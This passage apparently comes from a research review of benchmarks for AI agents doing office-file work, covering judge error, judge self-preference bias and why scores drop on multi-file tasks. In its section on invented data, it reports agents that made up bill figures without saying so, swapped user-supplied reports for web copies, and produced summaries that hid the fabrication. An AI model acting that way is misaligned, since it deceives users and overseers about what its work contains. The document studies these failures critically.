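With all three judges, a true gap of 30 points appears as 24. A gap between single-file and multi-file tasks would shrink in the same way if the judge were equally accurate on both. The strict and lenient judges' scores also differ by 10 points on the same work, so scores from two benchmarks with different judges are hard to compare even if both judges are 90% accurate.

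The correction is small for middling scores. If Workspace-Bench's judge wrongly failed 10% of met criteria and wrongly passed 10% of unmet ones, the benchmark's best score of 61.0% would correspond to a true 63.8%, and its lowest score with the Hermes harness, 27.1%, to a true 21.4%. Very high scores limit how many met criteria the judge could have missed. In Vals AI's version of Harvey LAB, the leading model was scored as meeting 96.3% of the criteria. A judge that recognised only 90% of met criteria couldn't have produced that result unless it also passed nearly all the unmet ones.

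A judge's mistakes distort scores much more when a deliverable must meet every criterion to pass. If a deliverable meets all 19 criteria and the judge recognises each one independently with probability 0.95, it passes only about 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). With 60 criteria, as in Harvey LAB, it passes about 5% of the time. If the judge recognises unmet criteria equally well, a deliverable that fails one of the 19 criteria wrongly passes only about 2% of the time. Independent mistakes therefore make all-or-nothing scores too low for good agents.

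In practice, mistakes are often *correlated*: they tend to occur together. Suppose a judge's file converter breaks on 5% of deliverables, so the judge marks every criterion for them as failed, but it makes no other mistakes. It still recognises 95% of the met criteria, but it passes 95% of perfect deliverables in full, compared with 38% when the mistakes were independent. A judge's accuracy on single criteria is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on whole tasks. The DocOps audit avoids this problem because its 95.3% agreement is for complete submissions.

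The judge's mistakes can also do more damage if they are correlated. Independent mistakes mostly average out over a couple of thousand criteria, leaving a random error of less than a point around the reported score that the formula predicts. But if the judge consistently misreads charts, a larger sample doesn't help. Every agent that presents its results in charts will lose marks, and the ranking will partly reflect which agents used tables instead.

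### Judges that favour a style or their own family

Some correlated mistakes depend on which model wrote the deliverable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, so they knew the right answers. When an output failed a criterion, some judge models were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it.

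That increase is relative, so its effect on a score depends on how often the judge already passes failures. If the judge goes from passing 10% of failures to passing 15%, an agent that truly meets 60% of the criteria gains two points, and one that meets 90% gains half a point. The bias can be larger on subjective criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias changed scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

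*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in judgements of medical answers. The judges seem to rate writing like their own more highly, whether or not the name is shown. Qwen, for example, ranked its own answers higher than other judges did, although those answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

AI judges don't always favour models from their own family. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to computer break-ins, averages the scores of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini judge, and none of them noticeably did so. A security expert also graded ten agent runs on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores and the judges' correlated at 0.96, though the judges were slightly stricter. Security checkpoints often have definite answers, which may leave less room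 for preference than a product strategy does.

In Workspace-Bench, the judge is a Seed model, and none of the seven models in the detailed results belongs to that family, so the judge favoring its own family can't explain their ranking. The judge could still favor a certain style, such as long, heavily structured reports, and that could affect the ranking.

The risk is harder to dismiss in EvoCowork, whose visual judge runs in Codex, OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score of five models on the hardest presentation tasks. If the visual judge also uses an OpenAI model, some of that lead could come from a bias toward models from the same family. But the visual score counts for only 30% of the total, and programs determine the rest.

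WorkBuddy similarly limits the effect of judge bias. Its judge determines between 5% and 30% of a task's score, so if bias led it to pass an extra tenth of the judged criteria, the score would rise by 0.5 to 3 points. Pombal and colleagues found that using judges from several model families reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it.

Several judges can agree and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying rubric wording without human labels. On one dataset, the procedure raised agreement among model judges by 0.069 on the alpha scale, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. A benchmark team that clarifies its criteria until all its judges agree would therefore still need to compare their verdicts with human ones.

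## How far scores fall from single-file to multi-file tasks

Comparing single-file and multi-file tasks is most informative when the same agents attempt both and similar checkers grade them. EvoCowork comes closest to this. DocOps and Workspace-Bench can also be used to compare easier and harder tasks, but their difficulty levels differ in more than the number of files.

### EvoCowork: one format or several

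Liu and colleagues ran two models in four harnesses on all 240 tasks. They also used three of these harnesses to set the difficulty labels. The fourth, mini-SWE-agent, is a simple harness built for coding. Scores in the table are averages out of 100. The gap is the average of the three single-format scores minus the cross-office score.

| Model and harness | Presentations | Documents | Spreadsheets | Cross-office | Gap |
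|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 49.2 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM 5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 47.6 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 28.7 | 14.3 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenCode | 40.9 | 36.6 | 15.8 | 6.9 | 24.2 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenHands | 20.7 | 37.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 37.3 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 23.1 | 14.3 |
| Sonnet 5, mini-SWE-agent | 47.9 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 36.9 | 38.6 | 34.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
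| Sonnet 5, OpenHands | 38.1 | 40.6 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 18.0 |

Cross-office tasks have the lowest score in seven of the eight pairings. In six pairings, agents score 13 to 18 points lower on cross-office tasks than on the others, a drop of about a third to nearly a half.

The exception is GLM 5.3 in OpenHands, which did even worse on spreadsheets than on cross-office tasks. A required file was missing or empty in two thirds of its spreadsheet tasks and about half of its cross-office ones. GLM 5.3 in OpenCode showed the opposite pattern, with files missing from 87% of cross-office tasks and 42% to 47% of the others. The unusually small gap in OpenHands and large gap in OpenCode therefore reflect whether the agent delivered its files more than how well it combined them.

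The difficulty tiers show where the gap comes from. These are the scores for GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, the best pairing overall:

| Tier | Average of the single-format sets | Cross-office | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.9 | 72.6 | 14.4 |
| Medium | 62.8 | 27.1 | 35.7 |
| Hard | 24.9 | 22.8 | 2.0 |
| Expert | 12.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Medium tasks make up 30% of each set but account for about 70% of the gap between single-format and cross-office scores. Agents score about as low on Medium cross-office tasks as on Hard single-format tasks. The gap is small on the Hard and Expert tiers because agents already score low on the single-format tasks there.

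Results for newer models cover only the Expert tier. Liu and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent to test five of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra led on presentations, and Kimi K3 led on documents and spreadsheets. On cross-office tasks, the five scored between 3.5 and 6.1, and none beat Sonnet 5.

There are only 12 Expert cross-office tasks, so one perfect solution would add 8.3 points, more than any of the five models scored in total. Liu and colleagues also chose these tasks because Sonnet 5 did badly on them in other harnesses. Even so, newer models did no better. The tasks may be very hard, or some of their checkers may reject good solutions.

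### DocOps: one document or several

In DocOps, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of L1 tasks, which require one small edit, and 23.7% of L4 tasks, which involve several documents. Jiang and colleagues averaged these figures over four setups. One setup restricts the agent to a fixed set of document tools and has a pass rate of only 13.8% over all levels, so GPT-5.5's L4 pass rate in its best setup is higher than 23.7%.

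The comparison between L1 and L4 mixes the effect of using several documents with the effect of doing a longer task. L3 is a better starting point, because its tasks are long but involve only one document. GPT-5.5's pass rate at L3 can be estimated from its other results:

- Over the four setups, it passed an average of 104 of the 210 tasks.
- About 36 of those were at L1 and 14 at L4, which leaves 54 passes among the 100 tasks at L2 and L3.
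- If it did no better at L2 than at L1, it passed at most 29 of the 40 L2 tasks.
- It must then have passed at least 41% of the 60 L3 tasks.

On that assumption, the pass rate falls by at least 17 points from L3 to L4. Even if GPT-5.5 passed 85% of L2 tasks, its L3 rate would be about 33%, still well above its L4 rate.

But scores also fall steeply among tasks that involve only one document. On average across the models and harnesses, agents passed 43.3% of the L2 spreadsheet tasks and only 5.8% of the L3 ones. At L3, they passed 12.9% of PowerPoint tasks, 20.3% of Word tasks and 23.3% of PDF tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low spreadsheet rate to the tight dependencies between parts of a workbook. A mistake in one cell can spread through formulas to other sheets, while a mistake on one page of a PDF usually affects only that page.

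The mix of formats probably doesn't explain the fall in scores from L3 to L4. More than two thirds of the source files at L4 are Word documents or PDFs, the two formats with the highest pass rates at L3. This is only weak evidence, though, because the format an agent writes may matter more than the formats it reads.

The scoring rule is a more serious problem because DocOps gives no partial credit, which lowers the pass rate on tasks with more requirements. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement would pass 73% of tasks with three requirements and 23% of tasks with 14, close to GPT-5.5's pass rates at L1 and L4. A fall this large could therefore occur without any special difficulty in combining documents, though the example doesn't show that the number of requirements caused all of it.

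### Workspace-Bench: Easy to Hard

Workspace-Bench reports two sets of scores by difficulty level. In its results section, agents met 51.4% of the criteria on Easy tasks, 46.0% on Medium and 35.7% on Hard. In a later passage, the figures are 57.6% for Easy and 40.5% for Hard.

The figures in the results section appear to come from the latest version. They average 43.4% when weighted by the benchmark's mix of Easy, Medium and Hard tasks, very close to the 43.3% average in the abstract. The two higher figures are probably left over from an earlier version with 15 pairings of model and harness instead of 28.

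An Easy task can require an agent to summarise several files, so the 15.7-point fall in scores from Easy to Hard tasks doesn't measure the fall from single-file to multi-file work. The "Hard" label is also partly defined by the two abilities on which agents score lowest, so the low scores on Hard tasks and on those abilities are largely the same result.

Annotators assigned these labels based on what each task requires, not on agents' scores as in EvoCowork's tiers, so the drop in scores is evidence that tasks of this kind are difficult. The size of the drop varies greatly between models. GLM-5.1 still met nearly 60% of the criteria on Hard tasks, only slightly less than on easier ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Hermes harness fell below 30%.

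The benchmark's published case studies suggest that the number of files is a poor guide to difficulty. They give the number of criteria met by each of the 28 pairings on five Hard tasks, which makes it possible to calculate an average for each task:

| Task | Files needed | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Set permissions for five roles in an online shop | 8 | 72% |
| Write a global product strategy | 9 | 55% |
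| Report on disparities in cancer mortality | 4 | 52% |
| Plan the second half of a year and update a tracker | 4 | 22% |
| Prepare a review deck after a strategy meeting | 7 | 14% |

The two tasks that need the most files have the highest scores. The permissions task requires a guide, a configuration table and a set of templates that should agree with one another, whereas the review deck draws on audio transcripts, survey results, behavioural logs and customer records. Five hand-picked tasks can't establish a pattern, but their scores differ by much more than the average difference between Easy and Hard tasks.

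### Difficult work in a single file

Tests show that single-file work can also be very difficult. *Mind the Gap* (2026), from Microsoft Research, introduces OfficeEval, a set of 200 practical tasks from a Chinese national exam in computer skills. Each task requires changes to one Word document, Excel workbook or PowerPoint presentation, sometimes using supplied images or data files. In one Word task, the agent has to turn a plain document into a brochure with a header image, three columns, a watermark and mail-merge labels.

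Programs grade each task out of 100, using about 36 criteria on average. In the simpler of two setups, the model writes a program to edit the file but can't run or correct it. The best model in this setup, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 36.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 36.2%. When the models worked as agents that could run and repair their code, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% in Codex. The agents' code ran without errors 98% to 99% of the time, so most of the lost points came from code that ran but made the wrong changes.

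It is unlikely that the grading programs were simply too strict, since answers shared by exam candidates online averaged 95.5%.

The exam has a foundational level and an advanced one, and moving between them can lower a score as much as adding files does elsewhere. These are the results without the chance to run code:

| Application and level | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word, foundational | 58.5% | 34.8% |
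| Word, advanced | 29.1% | 26.8% |
| Excel, foundational | 46.4% | 61.7% |
| Excel, advanced | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| PowerPoint, foundational | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| PowerPoint, advanced | 25.9% | 18.4% |

Claude's Word score drops by half at the advanced level, although the task still involves one document. On foundational tasks, Claude scores nearly 37 points higher in Word than in PowerPoint, while GPT-5.5 does best in Excel. A comparison of single-file and multi-file tasks could therefore show a large gap simply because the two sets use different applications.

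*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests longer business tasks built from financial reports and company filings. Agents have to create spreadsheets, find and fix errors in them, or present their data in charts. The best of eight models completed 34.89% of the tasks correctly, and accuracy on debugging was as low as 12.00%. Agents often failed to inspect the workbook properly or changed the wrong cells. In *MBABench* (2026), which tests complete spreadsheet tasks in finance, performance dropped significantly as tasks became harder.

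EvoCowork takes 19 of its 60 spreadsheet tasks from the SpreadsheetBench 2 sample, so its single-format sets include difficult tasks. Agents still score higher on these sets than on cross-office tasks.

### High scores on multi-file tasks

WorkBuddy's Office tasks typically involve several files, and some require deliverables that agree with one another. Yet the seven models in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* scored between 76.30 and 86.05 out of 100. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the highest score, and MiniMax-M3 in the same harness had the lowest. Average scores fell only moderately with difficulty:

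| Harness | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBuddy Code | 84.6 | 80.3 | 73.1 |
| Claude Code | 83.9 | 78.9 | 72.0 |

These scores show that current agents can meet most of the requirements of a multi-file task, but an agent could score 85 on every task without completing any perfectly.

WorkBuddy also gives an untouched workspace up to 30 points on some tasks. If every task gave 30 points for doing nothing, the models would have earned 66% to 80% of the remaining points. The real figures are probably closer to the published scores, since 30 is the maximum allowed, and would still be high for multi-file work.

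The results by task type don't consistently show that multi-file tasks are harder, either. GLM-5.2 in CodeBuddy Code scored 87.7 on extracting information from several files and 83.1 on applying complex rules. In Claude Code, its extraction score fell to 70.5, while its score for applying rules hardly changed. Each type has only a few tasks, so even differences this large may not persist if more tasks are added.

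### Why the scores can't be subtracted

GPT-5.5's best score is 86.1 on WorkBuddy's Office tasks and 68.8 on OfficeEval. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that multi-file work is 17 points *easier* than single-file work. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules, so the difference has no clear meaning. The benchmarks in this section measure success in several ways:

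| Source | Work tested | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* | One office file | Exam points earned | 68.8% |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Business spreadsheets | Tasks completed correctly | 34.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | One or several documents | Tasks that pass every check | 67.1% |
| Workspace-Bench | Files in a large workspace | Criteria met, pooled over all tasks | 61.0% |
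| Liu and colleagues | Several formats (cross-office) | Average task score, which can include appearance | 30.6 |
| *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* | Mixed office files | Average of rule and judge scores | 86.1 |

WorkBuddy advises against comparing its coding, web, office and security scores with one another, because it grades each subset differently. Comparing scores across different teams' benchmarks needs even more caution, because the tasks and the models tested also differ.

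Regrading every deliverable as complete or incomplete would put all the scores on one scale, but agents would still score higher on short, clear tasks than on long, ambiguous ones. To isolate the effect of working with several files, a benchmark has to keep its tasks as similar as possible in other ways.

### Testing the EvoCowork gap

EvoCowork gives the best available estimate of the drop because it keeps the model and harness the same, but its task sets still differ in several ways. The tier labels don't affect this estimate, because each overall average includes all 60 tasks.

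The cross-office tasks require 343 output files, while each single-format set requires 60 to 67. An agent therefore has more chances to leave out a file, which can reduce a task's score to zero. In one cafeteria-planning task, an agent wrote four of the five required files but omitted the calendar and received no points.

Missing files don't explain the gap for the best pairing, however. GLM 5.3 in Claude Code left out or emptied a required file in only three cross-office tasks, compared with nine presentation tasks, ten document tasks and six spreadsheet tasks. If all those attempts scored zero, removing them changes the averages as follows:

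| Set | All tasks | Tasks with every required file |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| Documents | 42.5 | 51.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 46.8 | 52.0 |
| Cross-office | 30.6 | 32.2 |

The gap grows from 15.5 to about 21 points. For Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, it grows from 14.3 to about 17.5 by the same calculation. Most of the additional loss on cross-office tasks therefore comes from what is in the files. More outputs mean more content to check, which shouldn't by itself lower an average score if agents earn partial credit for the parts they get right.

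Credit for empty submissions has even less effect, because it matters only when an agent submits nothing useful, and GLM 5.3 rarely did that in Claude Code. The presentation checkers give no such credit, but the presentation score is still 18.5 points above the cross-office score.

The visual judge probably doesn't explain the gap either. It contributes to the scores on 36 of the 60 cross-office tasks and on none of the document or spreadsheet tasks. If agents find it easier to produce attractive files than correct ones, the judge should raise cross-office scores relative to document and spreadsheet scores.

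Errors in the automatic scores are harder to dismiss. The scores differed from human graders' by an average of 7.4 points per submission on cross-office tasks and 3.8 on spreadsheets. In the worst case, if every cross-office score were too low and every spreadsheet score too high, correcting them would cut the difference between the two sets from 16.1 points to about 5 for GLM 5.3 in Claude Code. Under the same assumption, the difference from presentations would almost disappear, and cross-office tasks would score higher than documents. Errors this one-sided are unlikely, but Liu and colleagues' published audit doesn't rule them out.

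A different selection of tasks could also change the averages, by much more than repeating the same tasks does. When GLM 5.3 in mini-SWE-agent repeated the cross-office tasks, its score fell by only 0.4 points. If individual task scores typically vary by about 35 points around their average, which is plausible given the differences between the tiers, the 15.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The agreement between pairings doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all attempted the same tasks.

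Task length may explain some of the gap. GLM 5.3 in Claude Code processed an average of 1.23 million tokens on a cross-office task, compared with 0.74 to 1.03 million on the other types. But Sonnet 5 in the same harness processed fewer tokens on cross-office tasks than on documents or spreadsheets, and still scored 13 to 15 points lower. Token counts are an imperfect measure of task length, since an agent that stops before finishing uses fewer tokens.

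A fall of roughly 15 points therefore remains in most of these tests, although its exact size is uncertain. It applies to *producing* several related files, because the single-format tasks often require agents to *read* several files too. Spreadsheet tasks, for example, have nearly as many input files as cross-office tasks. The evidence that reading more documents lowers scores comes mainly from DocOps, whose scoring rule makes the size of the effect harder to judge.

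The biggest remaining problem for EvoCowork is subject matter, because 40 of the 60 cross-office tasks are human-resources tasks from AutomationBench. Agents might score poorly on these tasks even if they had to produce only one file. AutomationBench supplied only four presentation tasks, four spreadsheet tasks and no document tasks, too few for a reliable comparison within it.

A better test would give agents two versions of each assignment, with the same evidence and required facts. One version would ask for a single workbook, and the other for a workbook, a report and a presentation that agree with one another. Graders could then compare the workbooks directly and score the agreement between files separately.

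## Why scores fall on multi-file tasks

Working with several files usually adds steps to a task, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each of five steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). As with long rubrics, all-or-nothing scores therefore fall on longer tasks even if no single step is harder.

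Having more steps doesn't by itself lower average partial credit. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, and each step has one criterion, it meets 95% of the criteria on average, whether the task has five steps or twenty. EvoCowork's scores are averages of partial credit, yet they are roughly 15 points lower on cross-office tasks. Agents must therefore find the steps in these tasks harder, leave out more of the outputs, or make errors that cause them to miss several criteria at once.

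An error that spreads can lower a score sharply. If 12 of a task's 20 criteria depend on one figure, an agent that takes that figure from an obsolete file loses 60 points. An agent that makes this mistake on a quarter of such tasks loses 15 points on average, about the size of the fall on EvoCowork. A fairly common mistake could therefore be enough to cause the fall, though this example doesn't show that it did.

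Spreading errors also make the length of a task matter for partial credit. The last column below assumes that the first mistake spoils every later step:

| Steps, each with a 95% chance of success | All steps right | Average credit if errors stay separate | Average credit if errors spoil later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 61% |

Real tasks fall between the last two columns. In the hospital example, a wrong bed count for North Medical makes that ward's utilisation and the hospital total wrong, but doesn't affect the figure for Harbour.

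### Signs that errors spread

GLM-5.1's failures on Workspace-Bench must be concentrated in certain tasks, because it completed far more tasks than it would have if it failed criteria independently. In the DeepAgent harness, it met 61% of the criteria overall and met every criterion on 16 of 100 tasks. Rubrics have about 19 criteria each, so with independent failures it would have completed fewer than one task in 10,000.

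Scores may fall on multi-file tasks because some of these tasks are harder, or because an early error spoils much of the work that follows. The scores look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining individual failures.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the live web and presents the results in a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 64.7% of a task's checks on average but fully completed only 2.7% of the tasks.

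Comet scored low on checks of a file's structure, such as whether a deck has the requested slides, largely because the grading counted one mistake many times. It passed 60.8% of these checks and failed 124. Of those failures, 84 came from one seed task and its variants, for which Comet made a deck without the requested structure. Excluding those 84 failures, its pass rate would be about 83%, the same as on checks that compare exact values.

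KNOWS also records checks that can't run because something they depend on is missing. For example, if an agent never inserts an image, a program can't check whether the image is on the right side of the slide. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors, since the programs agreed with an expert on only 82 of 100 sampled checks. Each task requires one finished file, so the results show that errors spread within a file. How much further they spread across several files has not been measured.

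### Omitted content

Tang and colleagues had their model judge assign an error type to each criterion that an agent failed:

- **Constraint error:** the agent broke a rule about something like the file's name or location.
- **Missing content:** the agent left out important information.
- **Reasoning error:** the agent made a mistake in calculating, sorting, combining or relating information.
- **Process error:** the agent worked in an unsound way.
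- **Format error:** the output didn't have the requested structure.

Most failures involve reasoning errors or missing content, and this is fairly consistent across models and harnesses. Format and process errors are rare. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to find information buried in the workspace and combine it across files.

The term "missing content" describes the deliverable without explaining why the content is missing. The agent may have missed the information, found it and left it out, run out of time, or never written the deliverable.

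Missing deliverables seem to account for some of these failures. In the five published case studies, 26 of the 140 attempts met no criteria. Even a poor report with the right filename would usually meet one or two, so most of those attempts probably left no usable file. On the hardest case, a review deck about a strategy meeting, 11 of the 28 attempts scored zero. Excluding those attempts raises the average from 14% to 24%, which is still very low.

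Agents can also omit a file because of the order in which they work. In the cafeteria task from EvoCowork, the agent that failed to deliver the calendar stopped after 33 model calls because it had reached its token limit. Liu and colleagues found that the same model reached the same limit in an earlier version of the harness, but had already saved all five files. The number of missing files varies a lot with the harness, and on EvoCowork missing files don't explain the drop in score for the best pairing.

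### Wrong facts and calculations

Liu and colleagues sorted failed requirements into seven categories. They used fixed rules, and an AI agent for requirements that no rule matched. Wrong facts and calculations were the largest category in all 11 sets of results, affecting 15.4% to 55.8% of tasks.

The low end of that range is misleading because it comes from GLM 5.3 in OpenCode, which left out required files on more than half of its tasks, and a missing file can't contain a wrong fact. In Claude Code, GLM 5.3 delivered far more of its files and had a wrong fact or calculation in 55.8% of tasks.

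People reviewed 160 of the classified cases and found no errors in the assigned categories, which is good evidence that a failure labelled as a wrong fact really is one. But they saw only failures that the rules had flagged or couldn't match, so the review is little help in estimating how many problems the classification missed.

In one traced case, Sonnet 5 in Claude Code made a six-slide briefing on NVIDIA from a financial report. It produced a properly editable table, but gave the gross margin as 64.0% instead of 64.6% and got the previous year's operating expenses and income wrong. The agent made these mistakes with one source report and one presentation, so they don't depend on having many files. In a larger task, though, it could have copied the wrong margin into a workbook and a report as well.

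#### Invented data

Agents sometimes make up figures that they can't read from the files. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 64 attempts by agents and 48 by people on 16 work tasks. One task was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the images put plausible numbers in an Excel file and didn't mention that it had made them up.

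In another case, a user supplied company reports, but the agent had trouble extracting numbers from the PDF, so it used reports it found on the web instead. This might do no harm if the reports are public and the agent finds the right ones, but it would be unlikely to find a proper replacement for a company's private accounts.

Both agents turned an obvious failure into a plausible result, which is especially harmful when later work depends on it. If an agent invents an amount for a missing bill, the error carries into the monthly total, the report and the presentation. An empty cell might have prompted someone to look for the bill.

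Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages agents to invent data when it rewards them for producing an output without checking the steps or the quality, but they didn't test this by training agents under different rewards. The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, so the cases show that agents can invent data but not how often current ones do.

The team ran a small experiment on the bills task. They described to the agent how a person had done the work, by viewing the bills one at a time, extracting the data and then combining it. The agent followed this procedure and solved the task. Poor visual perception alone therefore can't explain the original failure. However, one success is weak evidence, since the agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

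The same kind of help failed on a data-analysis task where the agent got stuck finding its files. The agent succeeded after a person collected the files for it, so an agent can evidently know the right procedure and still be unable to carry out one of the steps.

### Losing track of the files

Jiang and colleagues classified DocOps failures by looking at which tests failed and at the record of the agents' actions. They identify three failure modes, which together account for most of the failed runs:

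| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Traced case |
|---|---|---|
| State tracking failure | The agent loses track of the document as a whole, such as its page order or hidden sheets | Individual PDF pages are edited, but the final file has outdated or misplaced parts |
| Semantic verification gap | The agent accepts a plausible output that breaks a requirement of the task | A spreadsheet looks complete, but key formulas are missing or wrong |
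| Destructive editing | The agent damages the file's native structure | A slide's table looks corrected, but the real table underneath isn't updated properly |

State tracking gets harder as edits accumulate, because each edit can change what later instructions refer to. If an agent deletes page 3 of a PDF, the old page 4 becomes page 3, and an instruction based on the old numbering affects the wrong page. With several files, the agent also has to remember which ones it has updated.

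The evidence that agents lose track in this way is indirect. When a page is out of order in the finished file, the agent may have known the right order but used a tool that put the page somewhere else. Records of the agent's actions can help, but they don't always show why the mistake happened.

DocOps also offers some evidence that errors spread more when the parts of a file depend closely on each other. On tasks that combine a few edits in one file, agents did about as well on spreadsheets as on presentations and PDFs, but on long single-document tasks their spreadsheet scores fell furthest. Mistakes spreading through formulas could explain this, but each format had its own tasks, and the long spreadsheet tasks may simply have been harder.

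### Checks that stop at appearance

The semantic verification gap is the most common of the three failure modes in DocOps. In the traced spreadsheet case, the agent produced plausible fixed values and formulas that seemed complete. Reopening the workbook to check that the right cells contained numbers wouldn't have revealed the problem. The agent needed to compare the formulas with what the user had asked for.

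Poor checking lets an existing mistake affect later steps. In the earlier arithmetic example, suppose the agent corrects half of its errors before moving on. Each step is then right 97.5% of the time. If an uncorrected error spoils everything after it, the checks raise average credit by about 7 points on a five-step task and 17 points on a twenty-step task. Weak checking could therefore contribute to the fall in scores on multi-file tasks even if agents check every file equally badly.

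Some failures happen because the agent never checks how its output looks. One EvoCowork task requires a workbook with pictures of washing machines, cropped to remove promotional text. GLM 5.3 in Claude Code inserted all five pictures, but one still had part of a badge and another had a blue text banner. Counting the pictures would not reveal these faults, which are obvious on sight.

The classifications are an uncertain measure of how often agents neglect to check their work. Jiang and colleagues label a failure a semantic verification gap when the agent produces a file that breaks a requirement such as a formula or a range of values. This label could apply both to an agent that never checked the formula and to one that checked it but misunderstood the request.

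A summary of an agent's work can be misleading too. In the workflow study, Wang and colleagues found that after creating a file, most agents checked whether it existed or what it contained, but that agents rarely reported departing from the instructions. So when the team's software used a language model to summarise each step, the summary often just repeated the instructions. One summary described a script for extracting data from five receipts, although the agent had made up the five entries.

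### Edits that damage files

An agent can make the requested change and break something else in the process. In the PowerPoint case from DocOps, the table looked corrected on the slide, but the agent hadn't properly updated the native table underneath. Anyone who later edits or copies that table may get the old contents. If the agent's next step is to build a report from the presentation, it could also read the old values.

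Lost formulas can cause similar problems. Suppose an agent replaces the formula for total bed-days with the number 72, then finds another admission and adds it to the log. The total stays at 72, and the agent copies that outdated figure into the report. A judge might classify this as a wrong calculation, although the error began when the agent overwrote the formula. Errors could plausibly spread this way, but none of the published cases shows the whole sequence.

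Jiang and colleagues describe DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), as a test of how much a document degrades when an agent repeatedly makes reversible changes. For example, an agent could split a list in two and then rejoin it. The final document should match the original, so any difference is either damage or an edit that the agent failed to reverse.

This design is useful because the original document serves as the answer key. A tester can also increase the number of edits while starting from the same document, which separates the effect of repeated editing from the difficulty of finding and combining information. The main result is in the paper's title, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*.

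Even small losses add up. If each pair of edits preserved 99% of a document's remaining content, about 82% would survive 20 pairs. But the benchmark mainly uses text formats such as Markdown, CSV and TeX, so it can't measure how often agents destroy Excel formulas or PowerPoint tables.

EvoCowork covers native office files. Invalid native structure affects between 5.0% and 22.1% of tasks and is the second-largest category of quality problem in most sets of results. Unrequested changes to protected content are much less common, at 5.8% or less. Agents seem to build the requested structure incorrectly more often than they damage something they were told to leave alone.

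### Why the records show so few disagreements

Keeping files consistent does not seem to be the main difficulty, since very few deliverables in EvoCowork's records contradict each other. Liu and colleagues report that changes to protected content and disagreements between files both affect at most 5.8% of tasks, and that the highest rate for disagreements alone is 3.3%.

These rates are somewhat too low for cross-office work because they also count single-format tasks, most of which require only one file. GLM 5.3 in Claude Code had disagreements in six of the 240 tasks (2.5%). If all six were cross-office tasks, the rate among the 60 cross-office tasks would be 10%, still far below the rate of wrong facts.

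For GLM 5.3 in mini-SWE-agent, the published figures allow a closer comparison. Liu and colleagues classified its failures on all 240 tasks and also on a subset of 120, half of them cross-office. Subtracting the two sets of counts gives the failures on the other 120 tasks, which are all single-format. If the single-format tasks in the subset had similar failure rates, the shares of tasks affected are roughly:

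| Problem | Single-format tasks | Cross-office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts or calculations | 38% | 64% |
| Unrequested changes in scope, or privacy violations | 2% | 30% |
| Poor tracing of evidence to sources | 2% | 17% |
| Invalid native structure | 13% | 8% |
| Disagreement between files | 0% | 7% |

The estimates come from one model in one harness, and small differences between them mean little. But wrong facts seem considerably more common in cross-office tasks. Damage to native structure doesn't seem much more common there, so it probably isn't the main reason the model and harness scored lower on these tasks.

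Cross-office tasks may have a higher rate of wrong facts simply because they involve more files. They require nearly six output files on average, and a task is counted if any of them contains a wrong fact. If each output file independently had a 38% chance of containing a wrong fact, about 93% of cross-office tasks would have at least one. The estimate of 64% is well below that, although many of the extra files may be short. So the increase from 38% to 64% doesn't show that agents are less likely to get any particular fact right.

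The jump in scope and privacy problems suggests that some of the lower score on cross-office tasks could come from their subject. Forty of the 60 tasks concern human resources, where files often contain personal information and an agent may have to limit what it shares. But requiring more files also gives an agent more opportunities to do something nobody requested, so the figures can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the number of files.

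#### Missed disagreements or consistent mistakes

The classification may undercount disagreements. If a workbook has the right figure and the report has a wrong one, a checker that looks for the right figure in each file records a wrong fact, not a disagreement.

Missing files also hide disagreements, because a checker can't compare a report with a workbook that doesn't exist. This pairing left out or emptied at least one required file in 27% of its cross-office tasks. Liu and colleagues don't count skipped checks as quality problems.

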